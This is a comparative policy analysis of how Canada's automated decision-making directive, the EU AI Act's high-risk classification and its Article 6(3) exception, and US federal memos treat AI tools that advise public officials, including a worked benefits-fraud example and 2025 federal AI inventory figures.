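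The directive also excludes decisions that do not affect anyone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as most policy analysis and programme evaluation. It separately excludes national security systems, but the guide urges departments to follow every requirement that would not harm national security. The guide says a department can sometimes publish an assessment without revealing sensitive information.

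A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board, which oversees technology across departments, for an exception. The department's chief information officer and the official responsible for the project must first approve the request. In the United States, an agency's own Chief AI Officer can grant a waiver.

### What the third and fourth reviews changed

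The directive originally required a review every six months. Bitar and colleagues, who conducted the third review, found this too frequent because the changes from the first had taken more than 18 months to finalise. They also found several larger gaps.

The directive did not cover decisions about the government's own staff and job applicants. Canadian media had reported that automated systems were using behavioural assessments to help shortlist candidates for senior federal posts, in a campaign to make the leadership more diverse. A biased tool could have undermined the campaign, and the directive would not have required anyone to assess the tool.

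The scope clause also caused confusion. It covered systems that "recommend or make" a decision, so readers could conclude that a system that did less than recommend was exempt. The drafters had meant to cover any system that could influence the decision, even one that only recognised text in an applicant's documents. Bitar and colleagues suggested replacing "recommend" with "support". The 2023 text instead refers to systems that make a decision "or a related assessment about a client".

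The checks on classification also had gaps. Departments did not have to publish anything about their peer reviews, and the directive did not specify when they had to publish the AIA, so a department could publish it long after launching the system.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) took effect on 25 April 2023 and closed most of these gaps. The directive now covered internal services such as hiring, performance management and security screening. Departments had to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launch. The amendments also strengthened bias testing, added questions about the reasons for automation, and moved to a review every two years. Existing systems had until April 2024 to comply.

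The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) focused more on enforcement. It was open for comment until January 2025 and proposed that a senior official in each department approve the AIA and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive. The Secretariat would publish a yearly overview. At levels I and II, the official in charge of the programme would have to approve the system's operation, which the 2023 text did not require.

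Another proposal would require departments to record each time a person overrides the system, and to use those records to find and correct problems. The records would provide some evidence of whether reviewers use their own judgment. Few overrides could mean that the system is accurate or that officials approve whatever it produces, so someone would still have to check a sample of the decisions.

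The Secretariat also proposed extending the rule to the agents of Parliament, which are independent bodies such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The 2023 text excluded them.

The *Policy Summer Reading List* from IAB Canada, an advertising trade body, reported that the updated directive had been published. The Secretariat appears to have adopted several of the proposals. The Government of Canada's current instructions require departments to approve their assessments as well as review them. They also mention a second reporting duty, which has the same number that the draft gave to the compliance summary. The current guide to the directive's scope no longer lists agents of Parliament as excluded.

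The questionnaire has also grown since the fourth review, when it had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes earlier changes to the questionnaire's criteria and scoring algorithm. A level II score from one year may therefore not represent the same risk as one from another year.

The fourth review also proposed a list of uses that would be unacceptable regardless of their score or safeguards. One example was police action against a person based only on an AI prediction that the person will commit a crime. Another was using AI to infer emotions and make a decision without human oversight. Both examples depend on how little a human contributes, so a department could argue that an officer's review exempted its system from the ban.

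## The EU rule: Annex III public-sector uses and the Article 6(3) exception

The EU already bans some uses, as the Canadian review proposed. For example, the AI Act prohibits AI that uses only a profile or personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A prediction that also draws on other evidence is legal, but it is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, which carries human oversight requirements.

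Annex III covers eight areas, and only the uses it names within each area are high-risk. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive in its draft guidelines of May 2026. (AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows a separate route.)

### What the list includes and leaves out

| Public-sector use | On the list | Outside the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, sorting people by sensitive traits, emotion recognition | Confirming that people are who they claim to be |
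| Education | Admissions and placement, marking, choosing a student's level, detecting cheating in tests | Timetabling, monitoring behaviour outside tests |
| Employment | Targeted job adverts, filtering and evaluating applicants, promotion, dismissal, monitoring performance, assigning tasks by behaviour or traits | Rotas based only on availability |
| Public benefits | Assessing eligibility for essential assistance and services; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | Grants to companies, most permits and licences |
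| Emergency services | Classifying emergency calls, dispatching and prioritising responders, triaging emergency patients | Long-term planning of staff and stations |
| Law enforcement | Assessing a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim, lie detectors, weighing evidence, profiling in investigations | Forecasts about places, administrative work by tax and customs authorities |
| Migration | Lie detectors, risk assessments of people entering, help with asylum, visa and residence applications, detecting or identifying people | Verifying travel documents, forecasts of total arrivals |
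| Justice | Helping a court to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case | Anonymising judgments and other office work |

The benefits entry covers only "essential" assistance, such as unemployment support, healthcare and housing aid. Permits and licences are not on the list, although losing one can leave a person unable to earn a living. The European Union's 2026 amendment to the Act gives biased scoring of permit applications as an example of how AI outside the high-risk class can restrict people's rights. The amendment lets the bodies that run such tools process sensitive personal data to check for bias, under strict conditions, but does not require them to check.

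The EU entry is less clear on fraud detection, which it does not mention. The American memo lists fraud detection among the presumed high-impact uses in benefits. The EU entry is probably better read as covering a model that selects claimants for investigation, since the investigation is meant to find payments to stop or reclaim. A supplier could still argue that such a model neither assesses eligibility nor revokes anything.

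The law enforcement entries mostly concern risks posed by or to particular people. Software that predicts which streets will have burglaries therefore appears to fall outside them, whereas the American list includes forecasts of crime in general. The EU entries also cover private companies acting on behalf of the police. But in the Commission's view, an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting for itself, so its system is not a law enforcement system.

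Whether a thermal camera is on the list depends on its purpose, as it does for cameras at border gates. A thermal camera that detects trespassers on a railway is not high-risk, but one that detects people crossing a border at an unauthorised place falls under the migration entry.

Whether the biometric entry applies depends heavily on the setting. A system carries out remote biometric identification if it is meant to identify people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Surveillance cameras on the ceiling of a metro station can meet this definition. Under the draft guidelines, the definition would not cover a system that checks visitors' faces against a terrorism watchlist at the entrance to a fenced-off city square, if the visitors know about the check and must stand in a marked zone facing the scanner. It would also not cover comparing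 a suspect's custody photograph with a police database, because the Commission considers the suspect actively involved.

The distinction exists because remote systems can scan many people without their knowledge. That is a good reason to treat mass surveillance more strictly, but it has little to do with the harm from a wrong match. A visitor whom the scanner mistakes for a terrorism suspect is in much the same position as a passenger whom the metro camera misidentifies. A person in custody also has little choice about being photographed.

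The other two biometric uses are sorting people and recognising emotions. Sorting is high-risk only if the system infers a sensitive trait. The Act already bans most inferences about traits such as race, religion and political opinions, which mainly leaves ethnic origin, health and genetic data. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools except for medical or safety reasons, and treats the permitted uses as high-risk. Inferring emotions from written text does not count as emotion recognition, because the text is not biometric data.

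### How the exception works

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a use listed in Annex III from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider shows this by meeting any one of four conditions. According to the Commission, the provider does not have to assess the level of risk separately, and a system can qualify even if some risk remains. The Commission wants the conditions interpreted narrowly because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights.

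The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. For example, a visa office could use AI to scan application files, make the text searchable, sort documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. Returning incomplete forms to applicants could also qualify. The visa office's tool would lose the exemption if it hid documents, labelled some as more useful than others or commented on an applicant's credibility.

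A system can also qualify by improving the result of a human activity, provided the official finished the work and reached a result before the AI was applied. The Commission's examples include tools that flag contradictions in finished work or link its conclusions to the evidence. A benefits office could use such a tool to check the reasoning in a decision letter. If the tool proposed a substantially different decision, it would no longer qualify, because an improvement must not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position.

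The third condition covers AI that detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. In the guidelines' example, public officials complete their eligibility checks, and the system then compares these with earlier checks to find inconsistencies. This condition allows the AI more influence than the others do, because an official who sees a discrepancy may change the original assessment. The Commission therefore requires a meaningful review of everything the first official considered. The system must also explain the discrepancy, and it may not propose a new outcome.

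Finally, a system can qualify for the exception by performing a preparatory task. The Commission's example is a tool that gives a benefits official the relevant law and internal guidelines. The tool qualifies because its output is general information. If it evaluated the particular claim or made a recommendation on it, it would play a decisive role and no longer qualify.

The last condition, for preparatory work, may exempt more than it appears to. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory text, gives translating initial documents as an example. A mistranslated date or place name in an asylum applicant's statement could make a truthful account look inconsistent, and an official who reads only the translation may not notice the error. Under the American memo, by contrast, translation is presumed to be high-impact when it directly informs an agency's decision.

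Providers cannot obtain the exemption by dividing a system into parts. If several components together materially influence a decision in a listed use, the Commission treats them as one system, even if some of them would qualify on their own. The same applies to AI agents that work together through linked actions.

### Profiling, the written assessment and registration

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability, economic situation or likely behaviour. This rule removes the exemption from most tools that score benefit claimants, job applicants or travellers, which are among the systems most likely to harm someone.

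Not every use of personal data is profiling. Grouping people by age or height need not be profiling if the system draws no conclusions about them. Customs software that assesses a shipment's risk from its route and contents does not profile a person, because it evaluates goods. But the person profiled does not have to be the subject of the decision. The Commission describes a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. This tool does not qualify for the exception, even though it does not evaluate the applicants.

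A provider that relies on the exception must document its assessment under Article 6(4) before selling the system or putting it into service. According to the guidelines, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose and the listed use it falls under, and explain which condition applies and why the system does not profile people. The provider keeps this document and gives it to regulators on request, but does not need their approval to release the system.

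Article 49(2) also requires the provider to register the exempted system in an EU database. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original proposal for the 2026 amendment, would have abolished this duty. The European Union kept it, calling registration crucial for "effective market surveillance and public accountability". Under the final text, providers no longer have to summarise why the system is not high-risk or list the countries where it is available, but they must still give its intended purpose and, in most areas, the condition they rely on.

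The summary was probably the most useful part of the entry for an outsider. An entry that cites "preparatory task" shows which exception the provider chose, but not why a tool that handles asylum files counts as preparatory. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control systems go into a section of the database that only authorities can see.

### The provider decides

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A public authority that only uses the system is a "deployer". The provider's classification of a system normally applies to every authority that buys it. An authority that builds a system for its own use classifies it itself.

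The provider classifies the system by its intended purpose, which it defines in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. It must do this before the system goes on the market, so the classification cannot reflect how a particular office will work with the output. This helps a small town council, which may have nobody able to assess a complicated product, and it prevents two councils from classifying the same product differently. But it relies on the provider, which has an incentive to prefer the exception.

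Suppose a supplier registers a tool that spots incomplete benefit forms so that staff can return them. The benefits office buys it and later starts refusing claims when the tool flags a form. The tool now affects who receives a benefit, which is a listed use. If this amounts to a change in the tool's intended purpose, Article 25 makes the office the new provider, responsible for all the high-risk requirements. Yet the office may see the change as a way to save time, and no change in the software would alert the supplier.

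The same rule applies when an authority turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for assessing housing claims. The European Union's amendment requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It can put this ban in its standard terms, leaving the authority responsible for a system it may not be able to examine.

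Authorities could catch some errors when they buy a system. The Commission encourages them to check the database for systems that use the exception, but does not require it. National regulators can also correct a classification after the system is on the market.

### How the exception entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such exception and treated every system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament both thought this too broad. In December 2022 the Council proposed excluding systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed that a listed system should be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. Providers who believed that their systems did not would have to notify a national authority, which would have three months to object.

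The negotiators agreed on the four conditions and the profiling rule in December 2023. They kept the provider's self-assessment but replaced the notification with the written assessment and registration.

The main argument for an exception is proportionality. Without an exception, the supplier of a tool that finds duplicate visa documents would face the same requirements as the supplier of a tool that predicts which applicants will overstay. A list of uses cannot easily separate the two, because both tools help officials examine visa applications.

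More than 100 civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, opposed the change in September 2023 and asked the negotiators to return to the original proposal. They objected that a company subject to the law would decide whether the law applied to it. They also expected regulators to lack the resources to check these decisions, which would give careless developers an advantage over responsible ones. The following month, the Parliament's own legal service warned that a draft of the conditions could create legal uncertainty and exempt systems that posed a significant risk.

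The final text partly addresses this criticism. The profiling rule keeps many of the most harmful systems in the high-risk class, and the Commission's examples make the conditions more precise, but the provider still makes the first decision. Parliament's notification procedure would have let a regulator object at the start, whereas under the final Act a regulator has to find a doubtful classification among the registered systems or learn of it from someone else. A provider that wrongly concludes that its system has no listed use does not have to register it.

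An exception was justified because the 2021 list included trivial tools. The case for letting providers use the exception without prior notice is weaker, especially for systems sold to public authorities, because the people they serve usually cannot choose another service.

### What high-risk status requires

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, recognise when they are relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for police, migration and border work if they consider it disproportionate.

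Article 26 requires the public body that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system performs, and keep its logs for at least six months. The body must also tell people when a system on the Annex III list makes or helps make decisions about them. Neither article generally requires a person to make the final decision, whereas Canada's directive does at its two higher impact levels.

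The rules are stricter when police use remote biometric identification on recorded footage to track down a suspect. Police need authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review, and must request it within 48 hours of starting. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone. The Commission notes that the first attempt to identify a suspect does not need authorisation, although the system is still high-risk.

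Public bodies must also assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before they start using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. Authorities will have to send the assessment results to their national regulator.

None of these duties applies to a system that qualifies for the Article 6(3) exception.

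### When the rules take effect

The European Union postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the harmonised standards, which covers quality management.

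Systems already on the market by December 2027 are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed. AI components of the EU's large border and police databases have until the end of 2030 to comply if they were in service before August 2027.

The transition period covers every unit of a product model if the first unit went on the market before the deadline. A supplier that sells one copy of a benefits system in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies afterwards, and an authority that buys one in 2029 could use it without the high-risk safeguards until August 2030. This spares authorities from replacing working software at short notice, but it also gives suppliers a reason to release products just before the deadline and avoid changing their design afterwards.

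The European Commission appears not to have adopted the final classification guidelines by early December 2026, although the law required them by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May and said it may update the examples over time. The consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, 2026).

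Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national regulators to follow the Commission's approach. A provider that departs from that approach would therefore need to justify doing so in its written assessment.

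## How each policy treats AI that advises a human decision-maker

Much of the AI that governments use in decisions about people summarises a file, scores a claim or suggests an answer, and an official then decides. *When is a decision automated?* argues that legal definitions of automated decisions fit these systems poorly, because the systems assist officials instead of replacing them. Coverage thresholds have the same problem, and the American one gives agencies the most room to argue that an advisory system falls below it.

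### Human oversight in the American memo

Vought addressed advisory systems in two adjacent statements. Under footnote 27, AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision. Under the other statement, AI can be found high-impact with or without human oversight.

The footnote and the sentence on oversight are compatible, although an agency that wants to exempt a tool can cite the first and a critic can cite the second. Suppose an asylum office has one tool that checks forms for missing pages and another that rates how credible each applicant's account is, and officers nearly always follow the rating. Under the footnote, the page-checking tool is not high-impact merely because officers use it in asylum cases. Under the sentence on oversight, an officer's signature does not exempt the credibility tool. Most advisory systems fall between these two, and the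 memo leaves agencies to decide which are high-impact.

Footnote 28 refers readers to section 6 for "additional details", but section 6 lists the presumed categories and does not discuss oversight. The footnote probably should have cited section 7, which explains how to think about risk. In that section, Vought counts a risk as coming from AI even if the AI "merely informs" the decision, and even if the officials do not know how much it influenced them. For example, an official who does not realise that an AI summary left out a document will sincerely report having made an independent decision.

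Section 7 only defines "risks from the use of AI" and does not set the threshold for high-impact AI. An agency can therefore accept that a tool creates such risks and still classify it as not high-impact. If Section 7 did set the threshold, it would be a strong argument for covering advisory systems.

### The personnel office's test

Kupor's memo of 27 August 2026 applies the principal-basis test to federal hiring in much more detail. His office consulted OMB when writing the memo, but its assessments are not official OMB determinations, and Vought's memo prevails if the two conflict.

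Under Kupor's test, an agency asks what "supplies the decision's justification". If an official's independent review supplies it, the use can be exempt. Kupor says this is because the justification does not depend on the AI, not because a human oversees the decision. He calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", so a human's formal approval does not settle it.

The wording of the presumed list is unclear, and in his memo Kupor follows the stricter reading for résumé screening. He treats it as presumed high-impact because its output "may serve as a principal basis" for a decision, and he requires an official to document any contrary finding to the CAIO. An agency therefore cannot skip the paperwork by asserting that the AI plays only a minor part. Kupor adds that the presumption does not cover every use of AI in hiring.

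The main weakness of the test is that AI can influence a decision without justifying it. Suppose an AI summary describes an applicant's management experience as thin. The official reads the whole application with that in mind, agrees, and cites the application as the reason for rejection. Because the application justifies the decision, this use of AI passes the test, although the official might have decided differently without the summary.

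Kupor partly anticipates this. He expects agencies to ensure that the official "would reach the same result on review of the source documents themselves". But an agency can check this only by having some officials assess the same files without the summary, and the memo does not require that.

### Résumé screening and candidate scoring

In résumé screening, the AI finds the relevant parts of an application and compares them with the job's minimum qualifications. Kupor considers this typically not high-impact if an authorised official reviews the "entirety of the package", including the AI's summary, and justifies the decision using the underlying documents. The AI must identify the documents it relied on, and the official must be able to open them. When the agency samples the results for accuracy, it must pay particular attention to findings that would remove someone from consideration. The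 same approach applies to checks of citizenship, disability documents and veterans' preference, the advantage federal hiring gives many former members of the armed forces.

If officials follow these conditions literally, the AI can save them only limited time. If 400 people apply and each application takes ten minutes to read, the official needs about 67 hours. AI that points to the right page will shorten this, but an official who still reads every application cannot save most of that time. Reading only the summaries would save much more, but it would make the use high-impact. Kupor wrote the memo partly to speed up hiring, so officials may feel some pressure to read only the summaries.

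When AI also recommends which applicants fall short of the minimum qualifications, or explains why a candidate suits the job, the file must contain the official's independent conclusion, with reasons that cite specific evidence from the application. If those reasons merely restate the AI's without checking them, the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

In candidate scoring, AI rates or ranks applicants against a crediting plan, the agency's scoring guide for the job. Kupor considers this use typically not high-impact, even when AI is the only scoring instrument, provided that an official certifies the results and each score can be traced to parts of the plan and to the applicant's own answers. If nobody can trace the score or review how the AI arrived at it, the decision rests on the score itself, and the use should be high-impact even if a human certifies it.

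The official should evaluate the whole package but may review how a score was derived "in summary form". A summary is enough for a plan that gives five points for holding a particular licence, because the official can see whether the applicant has it. A plan might also give up to 20 points for leadership. A summary could point to the relevant paragraphs without showing why they earned 14 points rather than 9, and that difference could decide who gets an interview.

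Kupor's warning concerns officials who merely ratify the AI's output "in practice", so the classification depends on how officials behave, which can change after the agency has made its determination. An official might read 30 files carefully and approve another 70 at a glance on the same day. The memo does not specify what share of cursory approvals would move the use above the threshold.

Kupor applies similar conditions to other stages of hiring. AI may draft interview questions if officials validate them against the job's duties and document that check before using them. It may check a file for missing papers before a final job offer, but an official must verify any flag that would remove a candidate from consideration. He notes that even delaying an offer affects someone's access to employment.

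### Rebutting the presumption with a form

Kupor's memo includes optional model text for agencies that want to rebut the presumption. In it, the official names the tool and its task, acknowledges that the use is presumed high-impact, and states that it is "not a 'principal basis'" under the agency's implementation. The official supports this with specific facts about the workflow, such as how officials review and adopt the output, then ticks one of two boxes and adds a "concise explanation". Requests for waivers go in a separate document.

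The form improves on Vought's memo, which requires only "written documentation". An agency that completes the form properly must give facts, not just assert that a human makes the decision. But those facts describe the procedure as the agency designed it. The form has no field for evidence of what reviewers actually do, such as how often they disagree with the AI.

An agency could not supply such evidence before launch, but the form could make it commit to collecting some by a set date. Instead, the agency promises to revisit its determination if the tool or workflow materially changes, or "if testing or audit results show" that the review controls are not working as documented. The second condition is useful only if someone carries out the tests or audits.

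### The case for the hiring memo and the objection to it

Adam Starr, the personnel office's chief information officer, argued that the memo would help "overly cautious" agencies, according to FedScoop. He wrote that too many of them had assumed any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Under that assumption, a tool that finds a licence number in a scanned document needs the same impact assessment as one that rejects applicants. Starr also argued that adding AI to human judgment leads to better outcomes. Another advantage of Kupor's test is that it gives agencies that want to avoid the extra duties a reason to keep their officials reading the files.

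Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, told FedScoop that the clear instructions were generally a positive step, but he was concerned that a tool could strongly affect an outcome without counting as high-impact. One of his examples was AI that assesses job applicants, because its summaries and recommendations would probably strongly influence who gets the job. He stressed that a high-impact label does not prevent an agency from using a tool, which Kupor also tells agencies.

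The more serious objection is that Vought's memo doesn't require anyone to test an agency's human review once the agency has claimed an exemption on the grounds that the review is careful. If officials gradually stop reading the files, the use should then count as high-impact, but the agency may have no monitoring that would reveal the change.

Kupor's memo partly addresses this objection. Agencies must verify, before deployment and periodically, that AI-assisted steps apply veterans' preference correctly, are accessible to people with disabilities and protect applicants' data. They must keep each hiring action documented and auditable, and still let people they find ineligible seek reconsideration. Older rules requiring agencies to base their assessments on the job still apply. The personnel office plans to look at AI-assisted steps when it oversees hiring it has delegated to agencies, which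 could provide some outside scrutiny.

None of these checks directly measures whether officials reach their own conclusions. The sampling that Kupor requires for résumé screening measures the AI's accuracy. If a tool is right about 97% of applicants and officials approve everything it produces, it might well pass the sampling. It would still be high-impact under Kupor's own test, and the officials would miss its errors on the other 3%.

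Agencies could reduce this problem with modest effort. A second official could decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's output, or a supervisor could insert a few known errors and record how many the reviewers caught. If the exemption required such a check, Kupor's test would stay the same and agencies would have some evidence that their uses meet it.

### Canada covers advice at every stage

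Canada's directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision, so Canada does not have to measure how far the officer relies on a system. According to the Government of Canada's scope guide, the directive covers any system that "makes or supports decisions at any point in the decision-making process". A system can support a decision by giving the officer information, by making an assessment that influences the officer, or by settling one step in a longer process.

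Canada's directive covers more than scores and summaries. The guide's examples include a system that offers an officer several options, one that matches records from different databases and presents them to the officer, and a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. Another is a résumé-screening tool that filters the best candidates for interview. The directive would still cover this tool if an official reviewed each application, whereas in the United States that review might put a similar tool below the threshold.

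Most of the excluded examples have no connection to a decision about someone's rights, privileges or interests. The rule covers summarising a client's information for an eligibility decision, but not summarising an unclassified news article for colleagues. It also excludes checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, because the guide treats this as clerical work that involves no judgment.

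A journalist or an auditor can check this kind of test more easily than the American one. They can establish that officers receive a score before deciding, but finding out how much weight officers give it would require access to many files and probably interviews. The disadvantage is that the directive covers some tools that barely affect decisions. A department would have to complete the questionnaire for a system that displays matching records, even if its officers rarely looked at them.

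The four impact levels limit that burden, but they also mean that the directive can cover a system without requiring a human to make the final decision. Under the 2023 text, a department with an advisory system at level II could later let the system make the decisions itself. The department would have to update its assessment first, but no officer would need to decide each case unless the new score reached level III.

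### Purpose and task in the EU guidelines

In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission calls a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether Annex III lists it, whatever role a human plays. Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog, tells companies that having a human in the loop therefore does not exempt a system.

The human's role can still help a provider show that the system meets one of the Article 6(3) conditions. But the European Commission says the provider cannot make the system qualify "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

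In the guidelines' examples on public benefits, a chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age can be exempt if the handler reviews the information. A chatbot that answers legal questions about the applicant's case is high-risk, even though the handler remains responsible for the decision. The European Commission also treats a tool as high-risk if it assesses whether an outside body should examine a healthcare application in depth, even if a case handler decides whether to forward it. The exempt chatbot only retrieves a fact, while the other two systems help evaluate the application.

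Summaries are harder to classify. The European Commission exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler who will use the summaries in deciding whether to grant healthcare benefits. It reasons that the tool only summarises and that the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It also exempts a tool that transcribes and summarises a conversation with an applicant if the handler was present and can check the result.

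These examples fit poorly with the European Commission's own account of preparatory work, which requires the output to be a general input to the decision. A summary of one person's medical reports is specific to that person, and what it leaves out can decide the case. A report might state that a claimant can walk 200 metres on good days. If the summary dropped "on good days", the claimant would look much healthier, and the handler would notice the omission only by going back to the report.

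For summaries, the EU, like Kupor, relies on careful reading. If the provider claims the exception, the AI Act no longer requires the public authority to assign competent, trained people to oversee the system. The provider can tell case handlers in the instructions to read the original reports, but it cannot make them do so.

The EU is stricter on scoring. Data Protection Report notes that the draft guidelines exempt software that extracts information from CVs but treat tools that score applicants' answers or rank candidates as high-risk. A US agency could argue that its ranking tool is not high-impact because an official traces and certifies every score, but the official's work would not change the tool's classification if a European ministry used it.

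The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had already considered a similar question under data protection law in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that treating the score as merely preparatory would create a risk of the law being circumvented.

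The ruling does not determine what Annex III covers, but it also depends on how the recipient uses the output. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that this approach is difficult in practice because the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and not when another does. An Austrian court later ruled that a public employment service's tool for assessing job seekers' prospects was lawful because advisers kept full authority to decide, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025).

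### One fraud tool under all three policies

Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims a year. An AI model scores each claimant's likelihood of fraud, and an investigator reads each of the 2,000 files in the top 2% before deciding whether to stop the payment.

In the United States, whether the score is a principal basis depends on which decision the agency examines. The investigator stops the payment because of what they read in the file, so an agency that examines only this decision can document that the score is not a principal basis for it. But the model selects the file before the investigator has read anything. The score is the only reason for opening the file, so it is clearly a principal basis for that choice.

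The agency would then have to decide whether being investigated significantly affects the claimant. It does if the office suspends payments during the investigation, and probably if the claimant has to attend an interview or find old documents. It may not if the investigator closes the file after ten minutes without contacting anyone. Kupor's remark about delayed job offers supports counting a delayed benefit as an effect, although his memo applies only to hiring.

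If 500 of the 2,000 files contain fraud, 1,500 honest claimants will go through an investigation even if the investigator makes no mistakes. The better reading is therefore that the tool is high-impact whenever selection leads to suspended payments or significant demands on the claimant. The memo also lists fraud detection separately among the uses it presumes to be high-impact, which suggests that its drafters considered it consequential. Even so, the agency decides whether the tool is high-impact, and it can choose to focus on the later decision to stop payment.

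Canada's directive covers the tool whichever decision the department examines. The Government of Canada cites launching an investigation into a person's conduct as an example of an administrative decision, and it lists estimating the probability of fraud in a transaction as a covered activity. The department's answers to the questionnaire would then determine how many duties apply.

The European Commission's draft guidelines describe a nearly identical case, in which a system flags applications for benefits such as sickness pay and a case handler then assesses whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission considers the system high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. If the final guidelines keep this example, they will remove most of the doubt about whether the benefits entry in Annex III covers fraud detection. The Article 6(3) exception would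 not apply, because predicting whether a person is likely to commit fraud is profiling.

An investigator might instead choose the files after tip-offs from the public and use the AI only to summarise each one. Under Kupor's approach, this use would fall below the American threshold if the investigator read the underlying file. In the EU, it could qualify for the exception if the investigator read the file and the summary did not evaluate the claim or highlight signs of fraud. Canada's directive would still cover it.

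If an AI tool recommends stopping a payment and gives an investigator its reasons, the EU would treat the tool as high-risk because it evaluates an individual case. A US agency could still argue that the investigator had checked the evidence independently, but that argument would fail if the investigator's notes only repeated the AI's reasons.

| What the investigator receives | United States | Canada | European Union |
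|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of a file chosen after a tip-off | Not high-impact if the decision rests on "independent review of the record" | Covered: "summary of relevant client information" | Exempt if "limited to summarising the information" and the investigator checks the file |
| A score that selects the top 2% | Depends on the decision for which the score is "a principal basis" | Covered: "estimate the probability of fraud" | High-risk: "materially influences access to such benefits" |
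| A recommendation to stop the payment | High-impact if the investigator "merely restates the AI-generated rationale" | Covered: "recommending approval or denial to an officer" | High-risk: "specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" |

The American entries for summaries and recommendations use Kupor's wording on hiring. A benefits agency does not have to follow that wording and could interpret "principal basis" more narrowly or broadly.

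The policies' results also differ if the investigators' habits change. Suppose a backlog builds up and investigators start stopping payments after reading only the AI's recommendation. The tool's classification would stay the same in Canada and the EU, where it was already above the threshold. In the United States, a use the agency had properly documented as not high-impact would become high-impact, even though nobody had changed the software. The agency would have to notice this itself and withdraw its determination.

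## What published inventories show

US agencies publish these classifications in their annual AI use case inventories. For 2025, 41 agencies listed 3,611 uses and labelled 445 of them, or 12%, high-impact. They put another 110 in a new category for uses that they presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. These totals come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which is built from OMB's data file, and they match press reports on OMB's publication. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counts 56 submitting agencies, possibly because some filed without listing any individual uses.

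Agencies chose all of these labels themselves, so the totals count the uses that agencies consider high-impact. The number that meet the definition may be higher or lower.

### What an entry represents

OMB told agencies to list AI uses at every stage, from development to retirement, and to include a use when in doubt. AI Analytics counts 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed uses and 314 retired ones; the remaining entries have no stage listed. More than half of the list is AI that agencies were still developing, buying or trying out, so the 12% is not the high-impact share of AI in operation.

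The inventories omit military, intelligence and national security uses, according to a 2026 study by the Brookings think tank, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. The study says they also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that the Trump administration launched in 2025. Agencies can withhold other uses from the public version where the law allows, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of the law. AI Analytics found 24 withheld entries.

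Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless the agency intends to build a tool for its own use or the AI already helps to "control or significantly influence" a decision about individuals. OMB took that phrase from the 2024 memo. A research tool can therefore influence decisions enough to need an inventory entry but not be high-impact, because it isn't a principal basis for any of them.

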